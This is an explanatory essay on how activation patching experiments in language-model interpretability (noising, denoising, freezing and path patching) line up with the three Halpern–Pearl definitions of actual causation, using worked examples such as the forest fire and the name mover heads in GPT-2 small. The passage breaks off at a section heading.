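# Noising, denoising and the Halpern–Pearl definitions of actual cause

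## What do activation patching and actual causation each ask?

Activation patching is an experimental method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A researcher runs the network on two similar inputs, copies some internal values from one run into the other, and records how the output changes. Philosophers and computer scientists who study actual causation ask what it takes for one particular event to have caused another, as when faulty brakes cause a particular accident. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a formal definition of actual causation in 2001 and an updated one in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015.

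Activation patching and actual causation both rely on changing one thing inside a system and checking whether the outcome stays the same. Interpretability researchers also report patching results in causal language. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, presents patching and related methods as ways to find the internal objects "causally responsible" for a behaviour. Whether a patching result supports such a claim depends on what counts as a cause and on what the rest of the network does while the researcher changes one part.

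### Copying values between two runs

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and gives a score called a logit to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The computation from prompt to logits is called a forward pass. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and then process these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how heads and MLPs read from a shared running total, the residual stream, and add their outputs back to it. A component is any part of the network whose output a researcher can overwrite, such as a head, an MLP or a single neuron.

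Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A model that has learned the facts continues the first with "Rome" and the second with "Paris". To find which parts of the model produce "Rome", a researcher uses the Colosseum prompt as the clean prompt, the one that yields the behaviour under study, and the Louvre prompt as the corrupted prompt. The two prompts share their language and grammar. A component that responds only to the sentence being English has much the same output on both, so copying its output from one run to the other changes little, even if the model depends heavily on that component. Patching between these prompts therefore picks out the components that respond to the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if the other prompt were an Italian version of the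 sentence, patching would instead locate where the model stores the language of the text.

To noise a component, such as the MLP in layer 10, the researcher first runs the model on the Louvre prompt and stores that MLP's output. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replaces the MLP's output with the stored one, and lets the pass continue to the logits. To denoise the MLP, the researcher instead stores its output on the Colosseum prompt and writes it into a run on the Louvre prompt. Researchers use noising to find patches that break the "Rome" answer and denoising to find patches that restore it. They commonly interpret noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the current default for measuring how important a component is.

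A patch at layer 10 doesn't change the activations in earlier layers, because a forward pass only runs from earlier layers to later ones. Those activations keep their clean values in a noising run and their corrupted values in a denoising run. The model recomputes the later layers from a residual stream that combines the patched output with the outputs of other components, so their activations may match neither the clean run nor the corrupted run.

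A researcher can also prevent a component from recomputing by holding it at a stored value, which is called freezing. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, compare two designs that change an upstream component by the same amount. Ordinary patching lets a downstream component respond, while the other design freezes the downstream component at its clean output, so the two can give different results. Some established methods already use freezing. In path patching, which tests the connection between two components, researchers can freeze other components at the values they take on the prompt being run.

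The usual metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so the metric suits a question about which city the model gives. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than the alternatives but warn that it can give a false positive. On the corrupted prompt the model strongly favours "Paris", so a patch that merely damages the model can lower the logit of "Paris" and raise the difference without raising the logit of "Rome". They advise checking the two logits separately.

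In symbols, let *x* be the clean prompt, *x′* the corrupted prompt and *Y* the logit difference. Let *M*(*x′*) be the output of component *M* on the corrupted prompt, and *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x′*)) the logit difference when the model runs on *x* with *M* set to that output. Up to notation, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, define the two effects on a prompt pair as follows:

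- Noising effect: *Y*(*x*) − *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x′*))
- Denoising effect: *Y*(*x′*, *M*(*x*)) − *Y*(*x′*)

In an invented example, "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 on the Colosseum prompt and trails by 3 on the Louvre prompt. If noising the MLP cuts the lead to 1, the noising effect is 3. If denoising the MLP cuts the deficit from 3 to 1, the denoising effect is 2. The two effects come from different runs, and neither determines the other.

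### A network as a causal model

The Halpern–Pearl definitions apply to structural causal models. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) divides the variables in such a model into outside (exogenous) variables, which depend on factors beyond the model, and inside (endogenous) variables, which the model's equations determine. In a model of an election, the inside variables might be each person's vote and the result, and the outside variables might be whatever makes people vote as they do. One equation would set the result to the majority's choice. A context is a setting of the outside variables. If the model is acyclic, meaning that no variable affects itself through a loop, each context fixes the value of every inside variable. An intervention replaces the equation for some variable with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged.

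A neural network fits this description closely. The prompt supplies the context. The embeddings, component outputs and logits are inside variables, and the trained weights fix the equations. Overwriting a component's output is an intervention in Halpern's sense, because the stored value replaces the one the component would have computed. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats patching this way and calls it an interchange intervention. The network receives a "base" input, and some variables are set to the values they would have had on a "source" input. Halpern assumes finitely many inside variables, each with finitely many possible values. A network on a computer meets that condition because it has finitely many parts and stores numbers to finite precision.

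The model is also deterministic. Chatbots often choose their next word partly at random, but they do this after computing the logits, and the same prompt run through the same equations gives the same logits. Each forward pass is acyclic, even though generating a long answer feeds each new token back into the input. The equations are also fully known. An economist has to guess at the equations of an economy, whereas researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables, as Geiger and colleagues put it, "with perfect precision and accuracy". In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) describes networks as complete causal graphs, which include everything that goes into turning an input into an output.

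Even with complete knowledge of a network's equations, we still have to choose which variables to use. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options, from single neurons through heads and MLPs to the output of a whole layer, and notes that the full graph is too large to interpret directly. Under Halpern's definitions, whether something is a cause depends on the causal model, and adding or merging variables can change the answer. Whether an MLP was a cause is therefore a separate question from whether a neuron inside it was, and the answers may differ.

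When we ask why the model favoured "Rome", we are asking about the run in which it did so. The clean prompt is therefore the natural context, and a component's actual value is its value in the clean run. This fits noising, which starts from the clean prompt. Denoising starts from the Louvre prompt, but interventions are not supposed to change the context. We can resolve this by counting the embeddings among the inside variables. A run on the Louvre prompt is then an intervention, within the Colosseum context, that sets the embeddings to their Louvre values. Geiger and colleagues similarly supply inputs to their networks by intervening on input variables.

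### From a score to an event

Actual causes are causes of events, which either happen or do not, whereas a logit difference is a number. A researcher therefore picks a threshold and defines the effect as the event that the logit difference exceeds it. With a threshold of 0, the event is that "Rome" scores above "Paris". In the invented example, noising the MLP leaves a lead of 1, so the event still happens with a threshold of 0 but not with a threshold of 2. The threshold must be below the clean lead of 4, because only an event that happened on the clean prompt can have an actual cause there. It should also be at least −3, because the corrupted prompt is a useful contrast only if the event does not happen there.

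Heimersheim and Nanda advise against all-or-nothing measures when exploring a network. Many components usually contribute a little each, so a threshold can hide a real contributor that fails to push the output across it, or give all the credit to one that happens to do so. This is sound advice for searching, but it matters less for causal verdicts, because the continuous measurement already determines the verdict at every threshold. If the noised lead is 1, the patch removes the event at any threshold from 1 up to the clean lead, and at none below. Thresholds are also hard to avoid. Mueller points out that researchers commonly keep the components whose effect passes some cut-off and discard the rest, which turns graded effects into yes-or-no causes. On a single prompt, such a cut-off is equivalent to a threshold on the output. For example, if the clean lead is 4, the components whose noising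 lowers it by at least 3 are the ones whose noising stops it from exceeding 1. Across prompts with different clean leads, the two rules can select different components.

### One output or an average of many

Philosophers distinguish actual causation from type causation. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a type claim. Halpern's example of an actual claim is that David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year, which could be false even though the type claim is true. Similarly, we can ask why a network put "Rome" ahead of "Paris" on this prompt, which concerns one output, or which components it uses to recall the locations of landmarks, which concerns a kind of output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classes questions about what would have happened in one specific run as counterfactual, and places them on a separate rung of the causal ladder from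 questions about interventions in general.

Published patching scores mostly concern kinds of output. Both papers led by Vaidyanathan average the effects over prompt pairs, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes the reported metric as an average over a population of intervention tests. An average can misrepresent individual cases. Suppose the correct answer leads by 4 on each of two prompts, and noising some head moves the lead to −1 on one and leaves it at 4 on the other. The average noised lead is 1.5, so the correct answer still wins on average, although the patch reversed the outcome on one prompt and did nothing on the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier findings that aggregate scores can mask failures on individual inputs. They also cite findings that when researchers extract circuits (sets of connected components behind a behaviour) prompt by prompt for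 a single task, the circuits fall into distinct families.

Moving from average effects to actual causes is easier in neural networks than in almost any other field. A doctor never sees the same patient both with and without thirty years of smoking, so must reason from groups. An interpretability researcher can run the same prompt with and without the patch and measure both results exactly. Every averaged patching score is computed from such pairs of runs, each of which concerns a single output. To ask about actual causes, the researcher needs to keep the individual results and specify which event counts as the effect for each prompt.

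### But-for causes and freezing

The simplest test of an actual cause is the but-for test, which comes from the law. An event is a but-for cause of an effect if the effect would not have happened without it, allowing everything else to respond to its absence. The test fails when something else would have produced the effect anyway. In the standard example, which Halpern uses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw broke the bottle, but it is not a but-for cause because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown.

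If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and then remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole. This reveals the dependence on Suzy's throw that Billy's throw had hidden. The but-for test has the same problem in neural networks, which can contain backup components that do little until another component is disabled. Mueller argues that interpretability research has largely taken the counterfactual idea behind the test for granted, and that it misses redundant causes as a result.

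Freezing a component requires a value, and a patching experiment offers two sets of stored values, one from each prompt. *Slaying the Hydra*, by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, is the published work that comes closest to joining the two subjects. It freezes selected downstream components at their values on the prompt the run starts from, which are the clean values for noising and the corrupted values for denoising. With the clean prompt as the context, only the clean values are actual values. Halpern's 2015 definition allows freezing only at actual values, while the 2001 and 2005 definitions also allow other values, subject to further conditions. *Slaying the Hydra* can leave the choice between the definitions open because it measures average effect sizes, but we have to choose one to decide whether a component was an actual cause of "Rome". No published work seems to match each patching experiment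 to the parts of the three definitions, so we have to work out the match from the definitions and the patched runs, starting with which run the frozen components' values should come from.

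## Which values may frozen variables take under the three Halpern–Pearl definitions?

When applied to a network, the 2015 definition allows frozen components to take only their clean-run values. The 2001 and 2005 definitions also allow other values, such as those from the corrupted run, if they pass a second test.

In these definitions, *X* is the candidate cause, *x* is its actual value and *x′* is some other value. (In the patching formulas above, *x* and *x′* were prompts.) The effect event is φ, and ¬φ means φ does not happen. Square brackets list interventions, so [*X* ← *x′*] ¬φ means that if we set *X* to *x′* and let everything else respond, φ does not happen. Suppose *X* is the layer-10 MLP on the Colosseum prompt, *x′* is its output on the Louvre prompt, and φ is the event that "Rome" scores above "Paris". The formula is then true if "Rome" no longer scores above "Paris" when we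 noise the MLP.

### The clauses that all three share

Each definition has three clauses, and Halpern gives the first and third in the same form for all of them:

- AC1: *X* = *x* and φ both happen in the context.
- AC3: *X* is minimal, meaning that no smaller set of variables taken from *X* satisfies AC1 and AC2.

Every component has its clean value in the clean run, so for a network AC1 requires only that the logit difference exceed the threshold.

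AC3 matters only when *X* contains several variables, because a single variable passes it automatically. Halpern notes that without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. Similarly, if noising one head removes the lead of "Rome", noising that head together with thirty others may remove it too, but AC3 rules out the whole group as a cause. When a minimal set has several members, the set is the cause and each member is only part of a cause.

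### 2001: any value, with a second test

In *Causes and Explanations* (2001), Halpern and Pearl illustrated their definition with a forest fire. In Halpern's later version, lightning strikes a tree, an arsonist drops a lit match, and the forest burns down. Each event has a variable that is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In one variant of the story, either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, and in the other the fire needs both.

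| Lightning | Match | Fire if either is enough | Fire if it needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (what happened) | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the fire needs both, the lightning and the match are each but-for causes. If either is enough, neither is, because the match would have started the fire without the lightning and vice versa. Halpern and Pearl's solution is to look for the dependence in a different situation, which they call a contingency. For the lightning, the contingency is that the arsonist never dropped the match. The first half of their second clause allows this:

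AC2(a) requires that the endogenous variables can be divided into two sets, *Z* and *W*, with *X* in *Z*, such that φ is false when *X* is set to some value *x′* and *W* to some values *w*, written [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ.

Informally, *Z* contains the process by which *X* produces the effect, and *W* contains the variables outside that process. To test whether the lightning caused the fire, we put the match in *W* and set it to 0. Removing the lightning then prevents the fire, so AC2(a) holds.

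AC2(a) is too permissive by itself. In the rock-throwing story it would make Billy's throw a cause of the broken bottle, since the bottle depends on Billy if Suzy doesn't throw. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a sufficiency condition:

AC2(b) requires [*X* ← *x*, *W* ← *w*, *Z′* ← *z*] φ to hold for every subset *Z′* of *Z*, where *z* gives the actual values of the variables in *Z′*.

To check it, we keep *W* at *w* and return *X* to its actual value. The outcome φ must then happen again, no matter which other variables in *Z* we also reset to their actual values. In the forest-fire example, we keep the match at 0 and restore the lightning, and the forest burns. The only other variable in *Z* is the fire itself, so resetting it to 1 changes nothing. The lightning is therefore a cause, and the same argument with the roles swapped shows that the match is one too.

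The resets matter more when a variable lies between the cause and the effect. The journal version of *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) describes two people who vote for a measure that needs only one vote, with a machine that counts the total. To show that the first vote is a cause, we set the second vote to 0. With the first vote restored, the machine counts 1 instead of the actual 2, but the measure passes at either count, so AC2(b) holds. If the clause had required the count to keep its actual value, neither vote would have been a cause on its own. The residual stream is also a running total, so changing one contribution usually shifts it a little. AC2(b) allows such shifts as long as φ still holds.

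Halpern calls the triple (*W*, *w*, *x′*) a witness, where *W* is the set of frozen variables, *w* gives the values at which we freeze them, and *x′* is the alternative value of the candidate. The witness for the lightning consists of the match, its frozen value of 0, and the alternative value of 0 for the lightning. One witness is enough to establish a cause, but to show that something is not a cause, we have to rule out every possible witness.

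### 2005: more combinations to pass

The second test turned out to be too weak. Mark Hopkins and Pearl found an example in which the 2001 definition makes loading a gun a cause of a prisoner's death, even though nobody fired that gun. Halpern and Pearl responded in 2005 by strengthening AC2(b) and leaving AC2(a) alone. Halpern's label for the new version has a "u" for "updated":

AC2(bᵘ): [*X* ← *x*, *W′* ← *w*, *Z′* ← *z*] φ for every subset *W′* of *W* and every subset *Z′* of *Z*.

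Under the 2001 clause, we set all the variables in *W* to their chosen values. The 2005 clause also requires φ to hold when we set only some of them and let the others behave normally. Halpern (2014) explains in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* that φ must hold even if some things happen as they do in the actual world. This makes no difference in the forest fire example. *W* contains only the match, so the one new case is to leave the match alone, and the forest burns with both the lightning and the match.

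The change had a side effect on AC3. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz, and independently Hopkins, proved that a cause under the 2001 definition is always a single variable. Halpern and Pearl stated that the 2005 definition had the same property, but Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that it does not. Two components can therefore form a cause together although neither is a cause alone.

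In a 2014 paper on causal models, Halpern asked whether the 2005 update had been necessary. Halpern proved that whenever the 2001 definition accepts a cause that the 2005 definition rejects, we can add variables to the model so that the 2001 definition rejects it too, without changing the relations between the old variables. But Halpern found that the extra variables can be unnatural, and that in some applications, such as tracing software errors, the program's specification already determines the variables. Similarly, a researcher can divide a neural network's layer into heads or a head's output into smaller parts, but Halpern's construction may require a variable that the network does not compute. The 2001 and 2005 definitions can therefore disagree about a network, with no natural way to remove the disagreement.

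### 2015: actual values only

Halpern's modified definition replaces both halves of the second clause with one condition, labelled with an "m" for "modified":

AC2(aᵐ) holds if there is a set *W* of inside variables and a value *x′* such that [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ, where *w* gives the actual values of the variables in *W*.

We can still choose which variables to freeze, and *x′* can still be any value *X* can take. But we can no longer choose the values of the frozen variables.

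The modified definition needs no sufficiency condition because it freezes variables only at their actual values. AC2(b) and AC2(bᵘ) require φ to happen when *X* is back at *x*, some of *W* is at *w* and some of *Z* is at its actual values. If *w* is also actual, each intervention sets a variable to the value it would have had anyway, so φ still happens, as AC1 already requires. Similarly, writing a component's clean output back into a network's clean run leaves the logits unchanged.

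Halpern and Pearl pointed out in 2001 that AC2(b) holds automatically if we freeze variables only at their actual values. They rejected this restriction because the effect depends on some genuine causes only when other variables are frozen at non-actual values. In an earlier definition, Pearl had distinguished the two cases. Roughly, he called an event an actual cause if the effect depended on it with the other variables at their actual values, and a contributory cause if the dependence appeared only at other values.

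Under the modified definition, neither the lightning nor the match is a cause alone when either is enough to start the forest fire. We can freeze the match only at its actual value, 1, and the forest then burns without the lightning. The same holds for the match if we freeze the lightning. If we set both to 0, the fire doesn't happen, and since setting only one of them to 0 doesn't prevent it, the pair satisfies AC3. The pair is therefore a cause, and the lightning and the match are each part of a cause.

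Many people would say that the lightning was a cause of the fire, so this verdict sounds odd. Halpern concedes in *Actual Causality*, the slides of a survey talk, that it seems to conflict with ordinary language, and he offers two ways to think about it. What we normally call a cause may correspond to one part of a cause under the definition. Alternatively, we can treat "there was lightning or a match" as a single but-for cause, since the fire would not have happened if that statement had been false.

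The modified definition distinguishes a fire that needs both the lightning and the match from one that either could start alone. Only when the fire needs both is each a cause by itself, and we don't have to freeze anything to show it. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, each is a cause in both cases. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) recovers the difference under the 2005 definition by using a measure of responsibility that Hana Chockler and Halpern had proposed. The measure is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes we must make before the effect depends on the candidate. The lightning's responsibility is 1 if the fire needs both, and 1/2 if either is enough, because we first have to remove the match.

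Under the modified definition, what counts as a cause also depends on how much detail the model contains. Halpern adds three variables to the example where either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire. They represent a fire started by the lightning alone, by the match alone, and by both together. Both occur, so the first two variables are 0 and the third is 1. If we freeze the first two at 0 and remove the lightning, the third becomes 0 and there is no fire. The lightning is therefore a cause by itself in this model, and so is the match. Halpern defends this result on the grounds that if we include the mechanism in the model, we presumably care which mechanism started the fire.

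### Why Halpern restricted the values

After 2005, other authors found more cases in which the 2005 definition accepts causes that seem wrong. Brad Weslake's example is a lamp with three switches, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp lights if at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1, and switches B and C are both at −1, so the lamp is on because B and C match. But if we move B to 1, the lamp is on with A at 1 and off with A at 0. The 2001 and 2005 definitions therefore count A's position as a cause of the light. The modified definition doesn't, because B has to stay at −1 or respond normally, and either way it still matches C.

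Researchers had dealt with such cases by adding variables or ruling out contingencies that were too abnormal. Halpern thought these remedies were not always satisfactory and that limiting the values of frozen variables handled many of the cases more simply.

Another of Halpern's examples shows that whether something counts as a cause can depend on values that never occurred. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only A is a cause, because A's 100 kilograms kill the fish whatever B does. Under the earlier definitions, B is not a cause if A could only have dumped 0 or 100 kilograms, but it is a cause if A could also have dumped 50, because the fish would then have died only if B dumped its 60.

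This problem could be much larger in a neural network. A layer's output can be a list of thousands of numbers, each with many possible values, so a researcher can search a huge range of frozen values for ones at which some component matters. The sufficiency conditions rule out some of these values but not all, as the lamp and the river show. Under the modified definition, each frozen component has exactly one permitted value on a given prompt, which the researcher can read from the clean run.

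The modified definition also takes less computation to check. Suppose a researcher proposes a witness for one component, with three frozen components in *W* and ten other components in *Z*. One patched run is enough to check whether AC2(aᵐ) holds for that witness. AC2(b) adds a run for each subset of the ten components, or 1,024 runs if the researcher tries them all. AC2(bᵘ) combines each of these with each subset of the three frozen components, for a total of 8,192 runs. Shortcuts may exist, but Halpern proves that a difference remains in general. Deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete under the modified definition, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The same question under the 2001 definition belongs to a class in which even checking a proposed solution can be that hard.

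### How the three verdicts are related

Halpern proves two results that link the definitions. The first, Proposition 2.2, is that a but-for cause is a cause under all three. If changing *X* to *x′* makes φ false while every other variable responds, then AC2(a) and AC2(aᵐ) both hold with *W*, the set of frozen variables, empty. The sufficiency conditions hold because setting *X* and any variables in *Z* to their actual values changes nothing. AC3 holds because *X* is a single variable. The definitions therefore agree that the lightning and the match are each a cause of a fire that needs both.

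The second result, Theorem 2.3, is that each variable in a cause under the modified definition is a cause by itself under the other two. Suppose *X*₁, *X*₂ and *X*₃ together form a cause under the modified definition. Changing all three then removes φ, possibly with some other variables frozen at their actual values. To show that *X*₁ is a cause under the 2001 definition, we move *X*₂ and *X*₃ into *W* and freeze them at their *changed* values, which the 2001 definition allows. Changing *X*₁ then completes the same intervention and removes φ, so AC2(a) holds.

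It remains to show that φ returns when we restore *X*₁. Suppose that for some choice of variables to reset, it doesn't. Then *X*₂ and *X*₃ are the only variables away from their actual values by intervention, and changing them is enough to remove φ. These two would satisfy AC2(aᵐ) without *X*₁, so the original set of three would not be minimal, contrary to AC3. The 2005 definition also requires φ to hold when we leave *X*₂, *X*₃ or both alone. If changing only one of them removed φ, that one would be a smaller cause, which AC3 again rules out. If we change neither, every variable keeps its actual value and φ happens by AC1. In the either-is-enough fire, the argument starts with the pair as a cause and shows that the lightning alone is a cause, with the match frozen at 0.

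The converse of the theorem is false. Switch A is a cause of the light under the two earlier definitions but not even part of a cause under the modified one, because B and C are each but-for causes and any set that adds A to them fails AC3. Excluding A seems right, but the modified definition can also exclude events that we might want to include. In a review of Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour imagine a gang leader who orders an obedient gang to join in a murder. They all shoot at once, and any one shot would have killed the victim. Nobody would have shot without the leader's act, so the leader is a but-for cause. A follower's shot is not a cause under the modified definition, because the leader's shot kills the victim anyway. It isn't part of a cause either, because the leader's act is already a smaller cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result "morally intolerable".

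The 2001 and 2005 definitions count the follower's shot as a cause, because the victim's death depends on that shot if we stop the leader and the other followers from shooting. A network can have the same structure. An early head may raise the logit of "Rome" directly and also cause a later head to raise it, with either contribution large enough to keep "Rome" ahead. If noising the early head removes both contributions, the modified definition counts the early head as a cause but not the later one, even though the later head helped raise the logit.

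Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about which definition is right. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares twelve new definitions with the Halpern–Pearl versions and recommends one of the new ones as a replacement. For patching, the choice of definition matters most when a component has an effect only while other components are frozen at corrupted values. A run that shows such an effect can satisfy AC2(a), but the 2001 and 2005 definitions also require the runs that test sufficiency, and the modified definition rules out the witness.

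## What does noising test when other components stay at their clean values?

If every frozen component stays at its clean value, a noising run tests AC2(aᵐ), the second clause of the modified definition. If the effect event no longer occurs in such a run, the patched component is a cause under all three definitions. If the event still occurs, the component may still be a cause, because freezing a different set of components could reveal that the event depends on it.

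### How a noising run matches AC2(aᵐ)

AC2(aᵐ) requires φ to fail when we set *X* to *x′* and hold *W* at its actual values *w*. By comparing this with the steps of noising, we can match each term to a part of the experiment:

| Term in the definition | Part of the noising run |
|---|---|
| Context | The clean prompt |
| *X* | The component that the researcher patches |
| *x′* | That component's output on the corrupted prompt |
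| *W* | The components that the researcher freezes |
| *w* | Their outputs on the clean prompt |
| ¬φ | The logit difference does not exceed the threshold |

If the researcher freezes nothing, *W* is empty and the run tests whether [*X* ← *x′*] ¬φ holds. Ordinary noising is therefore the but-for test, with the value from the corrupted run as *x′*.

If the researcher also freezes some components at their clean values, the run tests AC2(aᵐ) with those components as *W*. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the frozen components witnesses and give a formula for the size of the effect. If *x* and *x′* are the clean and corrupted prompts again, and *W*(*x*) is the clean output of the frozen components, the formula amounts to:

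- Noising effect with witnesses: *Y*(*x*) − *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x′*), *W*(*x*))

The event disappears if the second term is at or below the threshold. Vaidyanathan and colleagues score components by averaging this effect over many choices of *W* and many prompt pairs, whereas AC2(aᵐ) requires only one choice of *W* that removes the event on the prompt in question.

### Why only downstream components matter

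Freezing a component at its clean value makes a difference only if the component is downstream of the patched one, meaning that a change in the patched component can affect it. Any other component receives the same inputs as in the clean run, so it computes its clean value anyway. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore choose witnesses only from the components downstream of the patched set.

This rules out much of the network. The language model GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Heads in the same layer do not receive each other's outputs. If we number the layers from 0, a head in layer 9 can affect only the 24 heads in layers 10 and 11 and the MLPs in layers 9 to 11. Information in GPT-2 also moves only forward through the text, so components at earlier positions keep their clean values too.

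If we freeze all of those heads and MLPs, the patched head can still change the logits through what it adds to the residual stream. This is its direct effect. We could not also freeze the final residual stream, because the logits depend only on it and the patch would then have no effect.

Freezing can hide a dependence as well as reveal one. Halpern gives an example with four variables that are each 0 or 1. *B* and *C* both copy *A*, and *D* is 1 if either *B* or *C* is 1. In the actual case, all four are 1. If we set *A* to 0, *B*, *C* and *D* all become 0, so *A* is a but-for cause of *D*. But if we freeze *B* at 1, *D* stays at 1 whatever the value of *A*. Freezing *C* at 1 has the same effect.

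Halpern uses this example against an earlier definition by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, which follows one causal path at a time and freezes everything off that path at its actual value. An early head could similarly act through two later heads, either of which can keep the correct answer ahead on its own. Ordinary noising would show that the early head is a cause, but noising it with either later head frozen at its clean value would not. A researcher who freezes components should therefore also do a run with nothing frozen.

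### A worked example

Suppose the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" is *m* = 3*a* + 2(1 − *b*), where *a* is an early component and *b* is a later one that copies it. Both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. When on, the early component adds 3 to the lead, and the later one suppresses a contribution of 2.

The rest of the network adds nothing to the lead on the clean prompt and subtracts 4 on the corrupted prompt. The lead is therefore 3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. Since the rest of the network does not depend on *a*, it still adds nothing when we noise *a* on the clean prompt.

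| Run on the clean prompt | *a* | *b* | Lead | Exceeds 1? | Exceeds 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Noise *a*, let *b* respond | 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Noise *a*, freeze *b* at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No |

In the ordinary noising run, the lead loses 3 from *a* and regains 2 because *b* switches off. If we freeze *b* at its clean value, the lead still loses the 3 but doesn't regain the 2.

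If the effect event is that the lead exceeds 1, it still occurs under ordinary noising, so *a* is not a but-for cause. But it does not occur when we also freeze *b*, so *a* is still a cause. The witness consists of the frozen component *b*, its clean value 1, and the alternative value 0 for *a*. Billy's rock hid the effect of Suzy's throw in the same way.

If the event is that the lead exceeds 2.5, it does not occur in either patched run. In that case *a* is a but-for cause, and we can show this without freezing anything.

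Comparing the two runs also gives evidence about how a component affects the output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two circuits that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, a component affects the output only through a second component. In the other, it affects the output directly, and the second component takes input from the first and boosts or cancels its signal. With the second component frozen, noising the first changes the output only in the latter circuit. The worked example is of this kind, since noising *a* with *b* frozen lowers the lead from 3 to 0.

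### Path patching as a search for witnesses

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used this kind of freezing to find out how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other something. If a prompt says that Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The corrupted prompts have the same sentence structure but use three unrelated names, so no name is repeated and there is no single right answer.

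They call their method path patching. It measures how one head, the sender, affects the output through a chosen receiver, which can be an input to another head or the final state of the residual stream. It takes four forward passes:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and store the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt with the sender at its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. Let the MLPs and layer norms (steps that rescale the residual stream) recompute. Store the value that the receiver computes from these inputs.
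4. Run the clean prompt again with the receiver set to the value stored in the third pass. Let everything after the receiver recompute, including later heads, and measure the logit difference.

When the receiver is the final residual stream, the fourth pass only converts that stream into logits. The procedure is then equivalent to a single noising run in which *X* is the sender and *W* contains all the other heads, held at their clean values. This is the form that AC2(aᵐ) requires.

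Wang and colleagues first ran this version of noising for every head. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number) caused a large drop in the average logit difference. They named these name mover heads, because the heads attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output.

Ordinary noising gives a different result for head 9.9. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising the head lowered the logit difference by only 0.294 on average across 1,000 prompt pairs, while denoising it raised the difference by 2.575. They explain the gap as an interaction between the head and the rest of the model, which processes the clean prompt in a noising run and the corrupted prompt in a denoising run. Dependence on the clean prompt is appropriate when looking for an actual cause on that prompt, because we want to know what the head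 does alongside the other components' clean values. It is a problem for anyone who wants one number for the head's importance in every setting. The small effect is still a reason for caution about ordinary noising, which lets later heads respond to the patch.

After finding the name movers, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect them by making the name movers' queries the receiver. A head's query helps determine which positions in the text it reads from. They found heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The first search could not have measured this influence because it froze the name movers. In a third search, they made the inputs to these four heads the receiver and found four more heads that help detect the repeated name.

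Each search opened a path that the previous one had blocked and kept the other paths from the sender blocked. Wang and colleagues present path patching as an extension of causal mediation analysis and do not use the Halpern–Pearl definitions, but in the terms of those definitions they were searching for witnesses with clean values.

If one experiment shows that a sender changes a receiver, and another shows that changing the receiver can change the output, it doesn't follow that the sender changes the output. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. Yet the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. The fourth pass of path patching also avoids this mistaken inference, because it gives the receiver the particular value that results from changing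 the sender.

### When the receiver is another head

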